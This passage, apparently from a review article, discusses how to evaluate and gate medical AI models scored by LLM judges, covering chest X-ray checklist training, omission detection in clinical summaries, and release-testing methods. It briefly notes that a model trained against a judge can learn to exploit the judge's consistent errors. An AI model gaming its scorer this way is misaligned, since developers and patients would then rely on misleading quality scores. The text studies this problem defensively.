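*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the checker's two error rates on a sample that people have also labeled, then uses them to correct the reported rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying the same correction to several models without justification. It finds that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the worse one look better. A separate correction for each model matters most after training against a judge, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak judge's new credits became less reliable as training went on.

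### One set of checklists, three verdicts

Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, show how much the choice of checker can matter. They trained a model to help verify sentences in radiology reports. The model is given a chest X-ray, but not the sentence, and fills in a checklist of 12 possible findings. A separate checking model is given the checklist and the sentence, but not the X-ray, and decides whether the checklist supports the sentence. They trained the first model with GRPO, giving each checklist a reward of 1 if the checking model's verdict was correct and 0 otherwise.

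The test paired each sentence with two X-rays whose labels differed only on the finding the sentence mentioned, so the sentence was correct for one X-ray and incorrect for the other. Rejecting a correct sentence counts as a false alarm. The main score, discrimination, is the percentage of correct sentences accepted plus the percentage of incorrect ones rejected, minus 100%. A checker that ignores the X-ray scores 0%. Before training, the independent checker described below accepted 64% of correct sentences and rejected 38% of incorrect ones, for a score of 2%.

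Three checkers read the same saved checklists:

- the model that had supplied the training reward
- MedGemma, a medical model that played no part in training
- a simple rule that compares the sentence with the checklist's mark for that finding and counts a missing finding as absent

The table gives changes in percentage points on 273 pairs from patients not used in training, averaged over three training runs.

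| Checker | Change in discrimination (95% interval) | Change in false alarms | Upper bound on that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | +12.6 (+6.9 to +18.2) | −2.7 | +1.9 |
| Independent model | +11.8 (+5.2 to +18.6) | +3.4 | +8.8 |
| Training checker | +6.6 (+2.3 to +11.0) | +6.8 | +11.2 |

Discrimination improved according to all three checkers. But false alarms fell according to the rule and rose according to both models, so whether the category had regressed depended on which checker was used. The researchers had set a five-point margin for the rise in false alarms and required both checkers not used in training to meet it. The independent model's upper bound was 8.8, so the result failed the test. The data couldn't rule out a rise of more than five points, but they didn't prove one either.

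### Does "not mentioned" mean "absent"?

Much of the disagreement came from blanks in the checklists. If a checklist has no entry for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), a checker could either accept the sentence "No pleural effusion" or reject it as unsupported. Before training, the model listed an average of 10.4 of the 12 findings; after training, the three versions averaged 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9.

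During training, the researchers had put the findings in a fixed order and filled in every missing one as absent. The results in the table come from checklists with the blanks left in. When the researchers restored the training format and tested the same patients again, the two models' results moved in opposite directions:

| Checker | Discrimination, blanks left in | Discrimination, training format | False alarms, blanks left in | False alarms, training format |
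|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent model | +12.5 | +9.6 | +3.8 | −1.0 |
| Training checker | +6.4 | +11.2 | +7.2 | +2.0 |

The independent model measured about twice the gain that the training checker did when the blanks were left in, but a smaller gain than the checker in the training format. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance for another set of patients, where the two models' responses to the format differed by 6.2 points (interval 2.0 to 10.5). The repeat shown here, which they decided on later, found a difference of 7.7 points.

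They then tried six more checking models. When a checklist didn't mention a finding and a sentence correctly said it was absent, one model accepted the sentence 1% of the time and another 97%. The second model also accepted 83.5% of such sentences when the finding was present, so its higher rate didn't mean it was better at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones. Filling in the checklist's blanks made seven of the eight models accept nearly all of these sentences, correct or not.

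The two main checkers still differed even with an explicit instruction that unlisted findings were absent. When training penalized blanks, the model listed all 12 findings every time, but the researchers detected no further improvement in discrimination.

The effect may not generalize. A similar test with everyday photographs, where the models only had to record whether an object was present, showed no comparable difference between checkers. Also, software had extracted the X-ray labels from written reports, so even the simple rule measured agreement with those reports, not with a radiologist's reading of the images.

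### A regression that doesn't depend on the checker

The breakdown by finding is more worrying than the disagreement over false alarms. The trained model marked pleural effusion as present on 67% of the X-rays that had it, up from 7%, but also on 47% of those that didn't, up from 1%. These figures cover the 69 validation pairs that tested effusion and are averages over the same three training runs, not results from the earlier single run that the researchers used to develop the method.

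The model got better at recognizing effusion, with the gap between correct and false marks widening from 6 points to 20, but it also began to report effusion on almost half of the X-rays without it. This increase is hard to see in the average over all findings, where false marks rose only from 27.0% to 30.8%, because they fell from 82% to 39% for consolidation and from 70% to 48% for edema.

These numbers are counts of the marks on the checklists, so they don't depend on a checking model's opinion. A rise of 46 points is also far too large to be sampling noise, even with 69 pairs. Label errors could change the exact figures but are unlikely to explain a rise that large. A developer could reasonably act on this result while still unsure whether false alarms had changed overall.

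### Counting what isn't there

A checker can count false statements by going through a summary claim by claim, but counting omissions requires reading the whole record, deciding what mattered and looking for it in the summary. Omissions may also be more common. In one evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries, clinicians found 46 omissions and five unsupported statements.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses old clinician-written summaries to estimate which information matters. For 5,000 hospital admissions, a language model labeled which sentences in the notes also appeared, directly or indirectly, in the clinician's summary. A smaller model learned to predict those labels. For a new AI-written summary, the system picks the 100 sentences from the notes that a clinician would be most likely to include, and a judge model checks whether the summary covers them. The system reports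 any that aren't covered as possible omissions, at a cost of $0.03 to $0.13 per summary.

Two clinicians independently reviewed the top ten candidates from each of 25 admissions.

| Verdict | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Both confirmed an omission | 71 |
| Only clinician A confirmed it | 46 |
| Only clinician B confirmed it | 24 |
| Neither confirmed it | 109 |

At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 candidates, compared with 83 for a method that had a language model judge the importance of every sentence. This makes the system useful for finding possible omissions for a person to check.

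It is much less reliable as a count. The average summary had 5.6 omissions counting those that either clinician confirmed, and 2.8 counting only those that both confirmed. The two clinicians' Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43. Clinician A confirmed 117 omissions and clinician B confirmed 95. If A had reviewed an old model's summaries and B a new model's, omissions would have appeared to fall by 19% even if the new model omitted just as much.

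The review also can't measure how many omissions the system missed, because the clinicians saw only its candidates. The top 100 sentences contained about 52% of the sentences that the automatic labels marked as important, so a summary could leave out many important facts without the system flagging them. Lin and colleagues also didn't include control sentences that the summary already covered or that were clearly unimportant, so the review can't show how often the clinicians confirmed an omission that wasn't real.

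Comparing two models is easier than getting an exact count. If the same reviewers look for the same facts in both models' summaries, without knowing which model wrote each one, a strict reviewer will be strict with both.

### Deciding with imperfect scores

A category score can be reliable enough for a report but not for training. Readers of a report can see the margin of error, look at examples and ask for another test. Training uses the score thousands of times without those checks. Random errors in the score mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to exploit consistent ones. Developers should start reporting a category's score well before they use it as a gate.

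For release decisions, *AgentAssay* (2026) allows three verdicts. A version fails if the decline is statistically significant and large enough to matter. It passes if the test finds no significant decline and had enough power to detect one. Any other result is inconclusive, which seems the right label for many small changes reported in system cards.

As with the hospital's summarizer, an inconclusive result for a severe error is a reason to keep the old version until there is more data.

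People don't have to check every case to get that data. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that searches the web when uncertain and passes the case to a person if still uncertain. This limits the error rate among the verdicts it does give. The cases it passes on are probably harder than average, so the final count must include them. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adapts a test for whether a failure rate is below a set limit so that it accounts for the judge's mistakes.

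Before relying on a checker to block releases, developers could test it in four ways:

- Run the same model twice, as when counting negative flips, and confirm that the checker finds no difference beyond the expected noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this test.
- Plant known errors in both models' summaries, such as a changed dose or a deleted allergy, and count how many the checker finds. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a good result is only a minimum requirement.
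- Have experts label a random sample of each model's output, including claims the checker didn't flag. A sample of flagged claims alone can't reveal what the checker missed.
- Repeat the comparison with a different checker and with missing information treated differently. If the direction of the change reverses, the score isn't ready to decide anything.

A stronger test would cover many real updates. Experts would count the errors in every category before and after each update, and researchers would check how often the automatic scores moved in the same direction. If the scores did so for 19 of 20 updates, a team could reasonably use them to block a release, but 12 of 20 would be hard to distinguish from chance.
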